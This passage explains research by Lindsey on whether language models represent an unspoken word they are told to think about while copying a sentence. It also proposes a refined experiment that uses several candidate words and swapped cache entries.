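All these experiments put a foreign vector into the model. Lindsey also studied unspoken states that models produced themselves. He told models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared their activations with the vector for that word. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but even when told not to, they often represented it more strongly than other unrelated words. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

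This gives researchers a natural state to ask about later. But the instruction names the word, so a model that afterwards says it was thinking about aquariums could have read that in the prompt. A better version would list several words and tell the model to keep one in mind while it copied the sentence. Researchers could measure which word its activations represented most strongly and compare this with its later answer. Even if the two matched, the model could have chosen the same word again when asked, so researchers would also have to replace the cached entries for the copied sentence with entries from a run in which the model had kept another word in mind.
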